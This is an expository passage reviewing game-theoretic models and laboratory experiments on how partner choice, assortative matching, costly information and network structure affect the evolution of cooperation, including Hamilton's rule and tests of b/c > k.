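In every row, the assortativity index is exactly 1/3, which equals c/b, so the two types earn the same and neither grows. There is a second, unstable equilibrium with fewer cooperators. For a lifetime of 20 rounds, these cooperators make up about 9% of the population at that equilibrium, and they need roughly that share before they can spread among defectors.

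Some defectors always remain, because a defector that moves from cooperator to cooperator earns 4 in every round. Their presence also keeps cooperators loyal. A cooperator that betrays its partner gains 1 immediately but then has to search among singles, 39% of whom are defectors when the expected lifetime is 20 rounds. On average, it ends up 0.65 worse off over the rest of its life. If there were no defectors among the singles, it could find another cooperator at once and would gain by betraying its partner.

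A delay in finding a new partner would have a similar effect. Suppose a defector among cooperators must spend w rounds alone after each partner leaves, earning 1 in each. Ignoring deaths, its average payoff is (4 + w)/(1 + w), which falls below 3 when w is greater than 1/2. Izquierdo and colleagues assume immediate rematching in their main model, but report that their conclusions also hold with some delay or with a payoff for being single.

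They also simulated 400 players with a mutation rate of 5%. With an expected lifetime of 5 rounds, mutual cooperation almost vanished. With 50 rounds, it became established from every starting point they tried. At 20 rounds, the population could settle into either state and sometimes moved between them. In the cooperative state, about 68% of players were in mutually cooperating pairs, well below the 86% that the formula gives for very rare mutations.

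In one simulation, everybody started as a cooperator who never left a partner. Defectors who stayed with cooperators and left other defectors soon took over. As the original cooperators died out, these defectors had fewer players to exploit, and cooperators who left defecting partners spread in their place. Mutations made such recoveries easier, though they lowered the final level of cooperation. In a deterministic approximation of the model, cooperation arose from every starting point if players lived at least 38 rounds at a mutation rate of 5%, or at least 182 rounds at a rate of 1%.

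Players in this model can leave a partner without a reputation system or information about anyone else's history. However, newcomers copy strategies according to payoffs across the entire population, which is a natural assumption if the copying represents births but a demanding one if it represents learning. If players compared payoffs only with their current partner, leaving could only slow the decline of cooperation, as other kinds of assortment do under that rule.

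Moving between groups can also create assortment. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* calculates an index of assortment from the groups that form as individuals move in its simulations. Cooperators increased when this index multiplied by b exceeded c, in line with Hamilton's rule.

### Ties that adjust quickly

A player on a network usually has several partners at once and can drop one without losing the rest. Jorge Pacheco and co-authors introduced a model of this, called active linking, in 2006. As Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022) describe it in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, cooperators and defectors form links at rates that depend on their own type but not on the other player's. Links break at rates that depend on both players' types, so a link between two cooperators can outlast one between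 a cooperator and a defector.

If links change much faster than strategies, the share of possible links that exist settles at the formation rate divided by the sum of the formation and breaking rates. Call this share L for pairs of cooperators and M for mixed pairs. The network then has the same effect as a well-mixed population with different payoffs, in which each payoff is multiplied by how often the corresponding link exists. In the donation game, cooperators earn more in total than defectors if their share of the population is above

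cM/[(b − c)(L − M)].

Suppose cooperating costs c = 1 and gives a partner b = 3, and missing links form at a rate of 1. Links between two cooperators last 4 units of time on average, and links between a cooperator and a defector last a quarter of a unit. Two cooperators are then linked a fraction L = 0.8 of the time, and a cooperator and a defector a fraction M = 0.2, so cooperators spread if they start above 1/6 of the population. They can resist a lone defector as long as M/L is below (b − c)/b, which holds here because M/L is 1/4 and (b − c)/b is 2/3.

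The speed of adjustment matters because a player who starts defecting keeps its old links for a while. In the example, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 1.6 per possible partner. If it starts defecting, its payoff jumps to 2.4 and then falls towards 0.6 as its partners leave. It stays above 1.6 for about 0.12 units of time, roughly half the average life of a mixed link. Other players who judge the defector's success within that time would see it earning more than a cooperator and copy it.

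Researchers disagree about whether changing partners ever faster keeps helping cooperation. Some theories and experiments suggest that cooperation takes hold once ties change fast enough relative to strategies, while others find that an intermediate speed is best. Bara and colleagues reproduced a threshold in some versions of their model and found a middle range of speeds that favours defection in others. They argue that both results can follow from reasonable assumptions, and suspect that many such effects arise because studies stop after a limited number of rounds. The dispute is therefore also about how people choose partners and strategies.

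One linking rule in the study crudely represents the finding that cooperators are popular. At each step, one member of a random pair adds a link if the other cooperates and drops it if the other defects. If strategies stay fixed, cooperators form a tightly connected core with defectors around it. A mixed pair is linked half the time, because the defector keeps restoring the link that the cooperator breaks.

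Under the active-linking formula with L = 1 and M = 1/2, cooperators need an initial share above c/(b − c), which is half the population if b = 3 and c = 1. If a link needed both players' agreement, M would be 0 and cooperators would be ahead at any share. Fast adjustment is thus only a partial substitute for the right to refuse, because cooperators still need a large initial share when anybody can impose a link.

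*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) applies the same linking rule to players who can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. When links adjust very quickly, the strength of each link is the average of the two players' levels of cooperation. Players gradually shift their own level towards their neighbours' levels, and shift faster towards the levels of neighbours who earn more.

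The critical ratio of benefit to cost in this model is 3. If everyone cooperates at level m and one player raises its level by a small amount d, its cost with each neighbour rises by cmd, but each of its links strengthens by d/2. A link of full strength is worth (b − c)m to the player, so the player gains if (b − c)/2 > c, or b > 3c.

Russell and colleagues prove that in a population that starts as a mixture of full cooperators and full defectors, the average level of cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the initial share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). With b = 5c, this range is 25% to 75%. If the share is strictly inside the range, the final level approaches full cooperation as players respond more strongly to payoffs. These conditions are sufficient, so cooperation might also rise outside them.

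Without noise, the players converge on a single level of cooperation between the lowest and highest starting levels. Random changes let them try other levels. In a simulation with 11 players and b = 4c, these changes made cooperation drift upwards when ties adjusted to behaviour and downwards when every player had a fixed link to every other. The mathematical support for the noisy case is weaker, because the proof that a stationary distribution exists requires a noise variance above 4, with cooperation measured from 0 to 1, while one of the paper's numerical examples uses a variance of 0.01.

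### Groups formed by past contributions

An organiser who keeps accurate records can also sort players into groups, even if the players know nothing about one another. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, use the term "meritocratic" for matching rules that reward cooperators with cooperative partners. In a public goods game, such a rule might rank players by contribution and put the highest contributors in one group, the next highest in another and so on.

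Suppose 20 players form groups of five in this way, with r = 3, c = 1 and ties broken at random. At most one group then contains both contributors and free-riders.

| Number of free-riders | Contributors' average payoff | Free-riders' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

If everyone contributes, one player can gain by stopping, because the lowest group still contains four contributors. A second player would keep contributing, since it would earn 1.87 that way and 1.80 by free-riding. The single free-rider has no reason to start contributing, so one free-rider and 19 contributors form an equilibrium.

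Universal free-riding is also an equilibrium, since a lone contributor would lose 0.4. But it is fragile, because once one player contributes, another earns 0.20 by contributing too and only 0.13 on average by free-riding.

These figures assume that the organiser ranks players by their contributions in the current round. If the ranking is based on the previous round, a player who stops contributing stays in a good group for one more round. If the rest of that group contributes, the player's payoff rises from 2 to 2.4. If the organiser then moves the player to a group with four free-riders, it must contribute there to regain its place, and its payoff is −0.4 instead of 2. The player therefore gains 0.4 by cheating and loses 2.4 a round later. The penalty disappears if free-riders are so rare that the lowest group consists mostly of contributors.

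Researchers have built rules of this kind for the laboratory. Yang, Yue and Yu (2007), in *The rise of cooperation in correlated matching prisoners dilemma*, paired people who had similar histories of cooperating and defecting. *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies* (2019) describes a design that gives past actions different weights and adds dummy players who cooperate. The dummies are meant to raise the initial share of cooperators above the level from which cooperation can grow. Even with an accurate record, that first group is still needed, because sorting can reward cooperators only if they can meet other cooperators.

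### When assortativity evolves too

A rule for sorting people must also last, and those who profit from mixing will want to weaken it. Nax and Rigos model this conflict as a vote on the level of assortment. Players matched with their own type tend to vote for more assortment if they earned a lot and for less if they earned little. Players matched with the other type do the opposite. The index of assortment rises or falls with the balance of votes, while the share of cooperators follows the replicator equation.

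In the donation game, votes from mixed pairs cancel out under the voting rule, because the exploited cooperator wants more assortment and the defector wants less. Pairs of cooperators mostly vote for more assortment and pairs of defectors mostly vote for less, with equal strength. The assortment index therefore rises when more than half the population cooperates, for any b greater than c. The share of cooperators rises when the index is above c/b.

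If both conditions hold, cooperation and assortment reinforce each other until both are complete. If neither holds, cooperation and assortment both disappear. When only one holds, the outcome depends on which changes faster. For example, with b = 3, c = 1, an index of 0.5 and 30% cooperators, cooperation grows while the voters reduce the assortment it needs. Cooperation survives only if cooperators become a majority before the index falls below 1/3.

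Nax and Rigos prove that in all the social dilemmas they study, only complete assortment or random matching can be stable in the long run. Which of the two is more robust depends on the game. In a snowdrift game, complete assortment is highly robust if the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than half of what a defector gets from a cooperator. If it is less than half, even cooperators who meet each other tend to vote for less assortment, and random matching is highly robust.

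The all-or-nothing result depends on assortment being free. Nax and Rigos suggest that intermediate levels could last if maintaining them were costly. The voters in their model react only to their latest payoff and don't work out who benefits from the rule, so the model probably describes institutional drift better than deliberate reform.

Assortativity can also evolve as a trait of individuals. Newton argued, in a paper published in final form in 2017, that the stability result in *Homo Moralis* fails in this case. The earlier two-player public good example shows how. When the assortativity index is fixed at 1/2 and preferences are private, residents give 3.6 each and earn 47.5. Newcomers who meet only one another and give 4 each earn 48, so they can spread by sorting more than the residents do. But a rare newcomer who mixes freely with residents and gives only 2.8 earns 48.5, so less sorting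 can spread as well.

Even with complete sorting, outsiders who can still join a group can gain by giving less than its members. Among players who all give 4, a newcomer does best by giving 2.67, which earns it 50.7. The residents can keep the newcomer out by refusing it, but only if they can tell how much it is going to give.

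## Partner choice when information is imperfect or costly

People can learn something about how a newcomer will behave from a school report, an interview or a reputation, but this information may be wrong. *Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom 2002) outlines a model in which every player has a visible but only partly reliable label, "cooperator" or "defector". Players know that the labels contain errors, but they still prefer partners labelled cooperators. Players labelled cooperators can therefore turn down those labelled defectors, and everyone ends up with a partner who has the same label.

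### Imperfect labels

Suppose that 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors carry the cooperative label, and that the two types are equally common. Cooperators then make up 90% of the players with the cooperative label and 10% of the rest. A cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A defector's chance of meeting a cooperator is 0.18, so the assortativity index, which is the difference between the two chances, is 0.64.

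The same labels produce much less assortment when nearly everyone cooperates. In a population of 10,000 with 9,900 cooperators, 990 cooperators are wrongly labelled as defectors, while only 90 defectors are labelled correctly. Cooperators therefore make up 92% of the players labelled as defectors, so even a correctly labelled defector usually gets a cooperative partner. The index is about 0.07.

It is also about 0.07 when only 1% cooperate. The 90 correctly labelled cooperators then share their label with 990 defectors, so even they meet another cooperator only 8% of the time.

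Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the formulas for any error rates. If a share u of each type carries the correct label, the index simplifies to

a = (2u − 1)²x(1 − x)/[u(1 − u) + (2u − 1)²x(1 − x)].

It is zero when either type is absent and peaks at (2u − 1)² when the two are equally common. The table applies the rule ab > c with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Correct labels | Highest index | Cooperators must start above | Cooperators settle at |
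|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | They always die out | – |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 8% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With labels that are 90% correct, defectors earn more than cooperators when cooperators exceed 92% of the population, because so many of the players labelled as defectors are really cooperators. Between 8% and 92%, the labels separate the types well enough for cooperators to earn more. The two types therefore coexist with cooperators at 92%. Bergstrom notes that a 1987 model by Robert Frank, in which players give off partly informative signals, also leads to a stable mixture. Sobkowicz's analysis shows that a population of defectors is stable too, and that cooperators who start below 8% disappear.

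Sobkowicz objects that players know their own type, even if others misread it. A mislabeled cooperator would not willingly pair with an apparent defector. If all cooperators refuse apparent defectors, the population ends up with only one type. When nearly everyone cooperates and labels are 90% correct, a defector finds a partner only if it is mislabeled, so defectors average 0.3. The tenth of cooperators who are mislabeled also go without a partner, but cooperators still average 1.8.

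Refusing apparent defectors makes full cooperation stable, but only if cooperators keep doing so even when an apparent defector is probably a cooperator. When 99% of players cooperate, a cooperator without a partner would gain 1.75 on average by accepting an apparent defector. If players could change how choosy they are, this strict rule probably wouldn't last.

Gong (2022), in *Information-based matching explains the diversity of cooperation among different populations*, studies mutual choice on a square grid, where 10,000 players each have four neighbours. Two neighbours play only if each expects the other to cooperate. Player i bases this expectation on the share of past rounds in which the neighbour cooperated, multiplied by

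1 + sin(αU)/exp(βU),

where U is player i's own payoff, and α and β control the error. If both are 1, a player who earned 1 reads a record of 50% cooperation as 65%. Gong found more cooperation with this kind of matching than without it, and less cooperation when players read the same record more differently.

Gong describes part of the error as a cost of spreading information, but no player pays this cost, so the results concern mistakes rather than fees. The payoffs are also unusual in that a cooperator earns nothing whether it plays with a defector or stays out. Refusing a defector therefore neither harms nor protects the cooperator, but it does stop the defector from earning a high payoff that might lead others to copy it.

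### Paying to inspect a partner

Now suppose a cooperator can learn a candidate's type with certainty for a fee of 0.3, again with b = 3 and c = 1. If it replaces a defecting candidate with another cooperator, its payoff rises from −1 to 2. When a share d of candidates defect, inspection is worth 3d on average, which exceeds the fee only if d is above 10%. If the cooperator has to go without a partner after refusing a defector, it saves only 1, so d must be above 30%.

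A cooperator may also have to pay several fees to find a replacement. If it inspects random candidates one at a time, it pays 0.3/(1 − d) on average before it finds a cooperator. Searching is then better than accepting the first candidate unseen only if d is above about 11%, and better than staying alone only if d is below 85%. Like imperfect labels, fees make it hard for cooperators to spread when they are rare.

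Inspection keeps defectors from finding partners, so their numbers fall. But when they drop below 10% of candidates, cooperators who never inspect earn more than those who pay the inspection fee. As inspection becomes less common, defectors can return.

Suppose some cooperators always inspect and replace defectors at no further cost, while others trust everyone. A defector earns nothing if an inspector refuses it. Counting only the match that each player starts, inspectors earn 1.7, trusting cooperators earn 2 − 3d, where d is the share of defectors, and defectors earn 3 times the share of trusting cooperators. All three earn the same when 10% of players defect, 57% trust and 33% inspect.

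Under the replicator equation, the population circles this point without settling there. Inspectors displace defectors, trusting cooperators displace inspectors, and defectors displace trusting cooperators. The average share of defectors falls in proportion to the fee, so a fee of 0.03 would reduce it to 1%. At the point where payoffs are equal, everyone earns 1.7 instead of the 2 they would earn if everyone cooperated and nobody paid the fee. The population loses as much as if everyone paid the fee, although only a third do.

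According to *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, if cooperation succeeds despite the cost of linking, a link to a cooperator must be worth more than it costs, so players start linking at random and cooperation collapses. The paper also notes that some well-known models of partner choice, including active linking, fix the rates at which each type makes and breaks links, so they don't show whether players would remain selective if selectivity could also evolve.

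### Costs of rejecting and switching

Penalties that apply only when a player rejects someone seem to reduce cooperation less. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, players already know how their group-mates have behaved, but each rejection reduces their chance of playing at all. Cooperation remained at about 80% when each rejection halved that chance, and was still 72% when each rejection cut it to a tenth. The share of choosy players was 43% in the first case and 37% in the second.

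The timing of the cost probably explains much of the difference. An inspector incurs a cost for every candidate, including cooperative ones, whereas a choosy player who already has the information incurs one only after meeting someone it wants to reject. Being choosy therefore costs almost nothing when defectors are rare. The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* reports that John McNamara and colleagues also found that choosiness can reward cooperation when finding a new partner is costly.

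Reputation might help solve the inspection problem. A player who gives up some payoff to inspect partners and avoid defectors also helps other cooperators, because defectors then earn less and attract fewer imitators. Cooperators who don't inspect get this benefit without that loss. If inspecting also improved a player's reputation, inspectors would get something in return, although other players would need to be able to see who had inspected.

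In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, players can look for a reputable partner nearby for free, but they pay a fee for reputation information when they search the whole network. The fee lowers their payoff the next time they compare payoffs with someone. A wider search is therefore worth the fee only if it finds better partners than the free local search.

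### An experiment with inspection fees

Antonioni and colleagues tested the effect of fees with 120 students in Lausanne. Groups of 20 played a donation game in which a cooperator gave each neighbour 20 points at a cost of 10. Everyone started with four neighbours. Each group played for 15 periods, knowing only that there would be at least ten, and then played again on a new network.

In every period, participants first chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. They could then drop one neighbour or propose a link to a random stranger. Before accepting a link, they could pay 0, 4 or 8 points, depending on the session, to find out what the other person had just chosen. New links needed both players' consent, but either player could end a link alone. Participants never saw their neighbours' payoffs.

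| | Free | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the last five periods | 75% | 57% | 38% |
| Cooperation in the final period | About 80% | 55% | 35% |
| Neighbours per player at the end | About 6 | About 5 | Fewer than 4 |
| Candidates whom cooperators inspected | 95% | Just under 80% | About 60% |

Cooperation started at just under 50% in all three conditions. It rose quickly when information was free, and cooperators ended up in a dense network with a few poorly connected defectors around them. When information cost 8 points, defectors prevailed in every network.

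The average for the 4-point fee is a little misleading, because some networks ended up with a clear majority of cooperators and others with mostly defectors. With only 12 networks across the three conditions, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the fee at which cooperation breaks down.

Defectors almost stopped inspecting once they had to pay. They had little reason to inspect, since they lost nothing by linking to another defector. Cooperators stood to lose 10 points from a link to a defector, but they could accept a stranger without inspecting them and drop them a period later. Assuming dropping a neighbour had no other downside, inspection would be worth the lower fee only if more than 40% of candidates defected, and the higher fee only if more than 80% did.

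By this calculation, many cooperators in the 8-point condition paid too much. They may have disliked being exploited, or wanted to save their one link change per period for something else. Even so, they left about 40% of candidates uninspected, which gave defectors a good chance of finding new partners.

*Costly partner switching in human social networks reduces linking* (Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann, 2013) reports that a fee for new partners had a different effect. Participants played 30 rounds, and each earned €0.25 when they and a partner both cooperated. In some groups, every new link cost €0.10 or €0.50. These groups formed fewer links, but cooperation stayed high. The fee made it more expensive to replace a partner but did not hide how current partners behaved. It may even have discouraged defection, because anyone whose partner left had to pay for another.

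### Knowing reputations and knowing the network

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, varied what participants knew without charging them for the information. They recruited 364 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each round, participants formed links and then decided whether to pay for a public good that benefited only their neighbours. The four conditions varied whether participants knew the past actions of everyone or only their neighbours, and whether they could see who was linked to whom throughout the group.

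Cooperation was almost twice as high when participants could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only their neighbours', according to *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), the University of Cambridge's account of the study. The networks also became denser. This would be expected if people mainly need information before they form a link, because a record visible only to neighbours can help someone decide whether to keep a partner, but not whether to accept a stranger.

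Seeing the whole network had no effect on the overall level of cooperation, but combined with public records it changed who cooperated with whom. The most cooperative participants formed their own community, dropped less cooperative neighbours and refused their offers to reconnect. Each interaction in this community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community.

Gallo thinks this kind of separation is easier to defend when people exclude others for defecting. The same process could be harmful if they excluded others for something neutral, such as an accent.

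Public information does not always raise cooperation. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 participants play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Participants who learned the results of every game in their group did not cooperate more than those who learned only the results of their own games. Gallo and Yan's participants could use such information to decide whom to link with, which may be why it made so much difference in that study.

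The records in Gallo and Yan's experiment were also accurate. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* compares a similar setting with one in which reputations could be fake. As the title indicates, cooperation survived, but cheating was profitable. This roughly matches the model with imperfect labels, where defectors persist alongside cooperators because others mistake some defectors for cooperators.

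### Judging people by their groups

To group high contributors together, an organiser needs to know what each person contributed. Often only the group's result is visible, as when students receive a shared grade for a project. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* (2022) uses simulations to show how this can trap willing contributors in bad groups.

People who judge others by their group's contribution rate can rank a free-rider far above a contributor. For example, a contributor grouped with seven free-riders is judged by a rate of 12.5%, while a free-rider grouped with seven contributors is judged by a rate of 87.5%.

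The contributor may also stop contributing, which makes its own record look bad as well. The simulated players are either "prosocial", with a 70% chance of contributing in their first round, or "proself", with a 30% chance. After that, they respond to what the rest of the group does and to the payoffs from their own choices. By the model's formula, if nobody else contributed, a prosocial player's chance of contributing drops from 70% to 18% even before it learns from payoffs.

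The simulations placed 160 players, 40% of them prosocial, in 20 groups. Three times in 400 rounds, players could leave a group if they thought it contributed too little. The groups with the highest contribution rates then took the leavers who appeared most cooperative. In one version, leavers were ranked by the results of their previous groups. In another, they were ranked by their complete individual records, and the first groups also reflected players' initial choices. Prosocial players contributed less in the version that used group results.

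Ties between pairs of players can provide the missing information. Players in the simulations also had network links across groups, and occasionally played a two-person game with someone they were linked to. When a player applied to join a new group, members within two links of the applicant could see how the applicant had behaved in these games. They averaged the applicant's cooperation rate in the last ten games with the contribution rate of the applicant's old group.

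If the lone contributor always cooperated in these games and the lone free-rider never did, their scores would be 56% and 44%, which is the correct order. But if the free-rider cooperated in eight of the ten games, its score would be 84%, and the ranking would be wrong again.

When links formed at random, proself players often met cooperative partners and learned to cooperate in pairs, so their records looked much like those of prosocial players. Random links therefore raised contributions only slightly. Links that mostly joined players of the same type raised them much more, mainly because proself players cooperated less in pairs and became easier to identify. Prosocial players could then escape bad groups, though they still contributed less than they did with complete individual records.

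The benefit depends on how often people interact in pairs. It disappeared when each link was active in at least a quarter of the rounds, because proself players then learned to cooperate with their partners even if they kept free-riding in groups. The simulations also assumed that players interacted in pairs only with others who had recently behaved the same way. Without this assumption, the benefit was smaller but remained.

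Matching may not need to rely much on individual records. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* cites 2015 simulations by Nax and co-authors in which cooperation arose even when there was only a 1% chance that matching used individual records instead of group results. However, the simulated players all had the same underlying willingness to contribute, so the simulations could not show whether willing contributors would get stuck in bad groups.

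More accurate matching also deprives proself players of the interactions with prosocial players that helped them learn to cooperate faster in the simulations. Even when the ranking used complete individual records, proself players contributed hardly more than when it used group results.

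## Experiments on networks and in matched groups

Experimenters can put people in the positions the models describe to see whether they behave like the simulated players. In the usual design, each participant has fixed neighbours and chooses each round whether to cooperate with all of them or none. A comparison group plays the same game with neighbours who change every round. If fixed networks sustain cooperation by letting cooperators cluster, people with fixed neighbours should cooperate more.

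### Fixed networks that made no difference

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, made this comparison with 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities. Each group of 16 played 25 rounds on a virtual four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned €0.30 each, and two who both defected earned €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator got nothing. This is the donation game with a benefit three times the cost, plus €0.10 for each player. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned in total, as most imitation models assume.

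Cooperation started at about 70% whether or not neighbours were fixed. It then declined in both treatments, with no significant difference between them, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) varied the shape of the network. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and put 24 at a time on one of five networks, in which everyone had five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network with few triangles. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. Each point contributed gave the contributor and each neighbour 0.4 points. Players saw their neighbours' contributions but not their payoffs. Contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks.

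The largest of these experiments involved 1,229 Spanish pupils aged 17 and 18. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 of them on a square grid with four neighbours each, and the rest on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Two cooperators got 7 units each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. The pupils could see their neighbours' choices and payoffs, with the payoffs adjusted for the number of neighbours.

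Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, although simulations had suggested that the unequal network would especially favour cooperation. The same pupils also played 59 rounds with changing neighbours, and cooperation was already low when those rounds began. Because the pupils had learned from one treatment before playing the other, comparing the two networks is more informative than comparing fixed with changing neighbours.

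### A test of b/c > k

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs too low for the network to sustain cooperation. They arranged people in a ring, where each cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. Players saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

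In the laboratory, 109 participants at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when participants kept the same positions and declined when the experimenters reshuffled them every round.

A larger online experiment with 1,163 people combined three values of b/c (2, 4 and 6) with three numbers of neighbours, k (also 2, 4 and 6). Players didn't know that games would last 15 rounds. In the second half, cooperation held steady in the treatments where b/c exceeded k and kept falling in the others. The odds of cooperating in the last round were about twice as high when b/c exceeded k, and still about 1.6 times as high after allowing for the effect of b/c itself. Cooperation again declined when players were reshuffled.

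The table compares these payoffs with the exact threshold given earlier for regular networks with death-birth updating. The Spanish payoffs do not form a donation game, but under a general version of the rule they are equivalent to a b/c of 5.7.

| Participants | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c | Required b/c | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students, grid | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | Declined |
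| Online players, connected networks | 24 | 5 | 3.3 | 7.9 | Declined |
| Spanish pupils, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Declined |
| Yale participants, ring | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | Stable |
| Online players, ring | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Online players, ring | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |

(The figure of 3.3 for Suri and Watts's game counts the 0.4 points that contributors get back. Rand and colleagues give 2.67, which is also too low.)

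Payoffs can therefore explain the results in Germany and in Suri and Watts's experiment. The students needed a ratio of 7, not 4, because their groups were small. But payoffs do not explain why cooperation declined among the Spanish pupils. Rand and colleagues reply that there was only one group on each of the two Spanish networks, and that teenagers may experiment more. Both points are fair, although it would be a striking coincidence if cooperation declined almost identically in two groups of over 600 people.

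An experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) also failed to produce stable cooperation with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. Participants had to work out the payoffs from the results, so they may have tried different choices just to learn the game.

### Clusters or reciprocity?

The length of the game does not explain the difference either. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, suggested that 25 rounds were too few for Traulsen and colleagues to see an effect. Helbing and Yu recommended at least 60 rounds because average payoffs in one version of their simulations recovered only after about 40. But cooperation among the Spanish pupils was still low after 51 rounds, while Rand and colleagues found a difference within 15.

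Repetition is harder to rule out because reshuffling both breaks up clusters and prevents people from rewarding or punishing the neighbours they have just played with. Rand and colleagues point out that cooperation declined in earlier experiments even though neighbours were fixed there too. However, the value of reciprocity also depends on payoffs and the number of neighbours.

Suppose everyone cooperates and one player defects for a single round. The player saves kc but loses b if just one neighbour responds by defecting for a round. Defecting therefore leaves the player worse off when b > kc, or equivalently b/c > k. Experimental results that fit the rule could therefore support either explanation.

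The two predictions differ for the Spanish payoffs. A pupil with four cooperating neighbours gained 12 units by defecting for a round, but lost only 7 in the next round if one neighbour retaliated and the pupil went back to cooperating. This calculation predicts that cooperation should be fragile, as it was, whereas the evolutionary rule predicts that it should succeed. The calculation is crude, since neighbours may retaliate for longer or not at all, but it fits all the experiments in the table.

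Rand and colleagues mention that the rule might also hold because some people only want to avoid a loss. When b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns more than if everyone defected, so these people might keep cooperating. This explanation doesn't fit the Spanish result, because a cooperator in that experiment could never earn less than if everyone defected.

In the online experiment, cooperators formed clusters when b/c exceeded k. Their share of cooperating neighbours was about 0.14 higher than defectors', compared with almost no difference in the other treatments. This difference is the assortativity index, a. By the rule ab > c, an index of 0.14 would let cooperators earn more than defectors only if b/c were above 7, and no treatment had a ratio above 6. Consistent with this, defectors earned slightly more than cooperators on average, although the difference was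 not significant.

The clusters were also much looser than the theory behind b/c > k implies. In a large population, that theory gives an index of 1/(k − 1), which is 1 with two neighbours and 1/3 with four. The rule predicted where cooperation would last, but the players probably did not sustain it in the way the model describes.

### How people revise their choices

Traulsen and colleagues measured how participants changed strategy. At the start, 62% of choices matched the rule of copying the highest earner, including oneself. The share that did not match fell by about 4% per round. People often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using. Cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 28% of the time, though this happened in only 45 cases, and defectors with only defecting neighbours cooperated 25% of the time. In simulations with this much random switching, fixed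 and changing neighbours led to almost the same level of cooperation.

These switches correspond to mutations in the models, which usually assume that mutations are rare. People seem to switch more or less often depending on the game. In the online experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time when b/c was at or below k, but only 5.1% of the time when it was above. They calculate that even with a switching rate of 5.1%, cooperation on a large network needs a b/c ratio of 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. The ratios in all their successful treatments exceeded these figures. But if good payoffs reduce switching, a model with a fixed mutation rate leaves out part of the explanation.

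The evidence on whether people respond to payoffs conflicts. The German students were more likely to switch strategy when a neighbour using the other one had earned more. The Spanish pupils' choices did not depend on the payoff differences they saw. Pupils who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, whatever their neighbours had done. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation.

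This behaviour conflicts with death-birth updating, in which a player's last choice has no effect on the next one. It also makes the network less important, because conditional cooperators cooperate when their neighbours do but give up when neighbours defect, and clusters can reinforce either response. A model by some of the same researchers, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), had predicted from behaviour in earlier experiments that the type of network would make no difference. The Spanish experiment confirmed this prediction, although the model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation.

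Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, also found that people revised their choices in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. The participants did not follow the popular update rules that favour cooperation in simulations. Several other rules may fit the data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains the Spanish results by a mixture of self-interest and a tendency to follow local norms, while *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) explains them by learning.

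The experiments on fixed networks test whether people copy successful neighbours when they can see everyone's payoffs, and at best people sometimes do. The experiments do not establish how much seeing the payoffs matters. Suri and Watts hid neighbours' payoffs, but their b/c was too low for cooperation to succeed anyway. A better test would keep b/c well above the threshold and vary only whether people can see what their neighbours earn.

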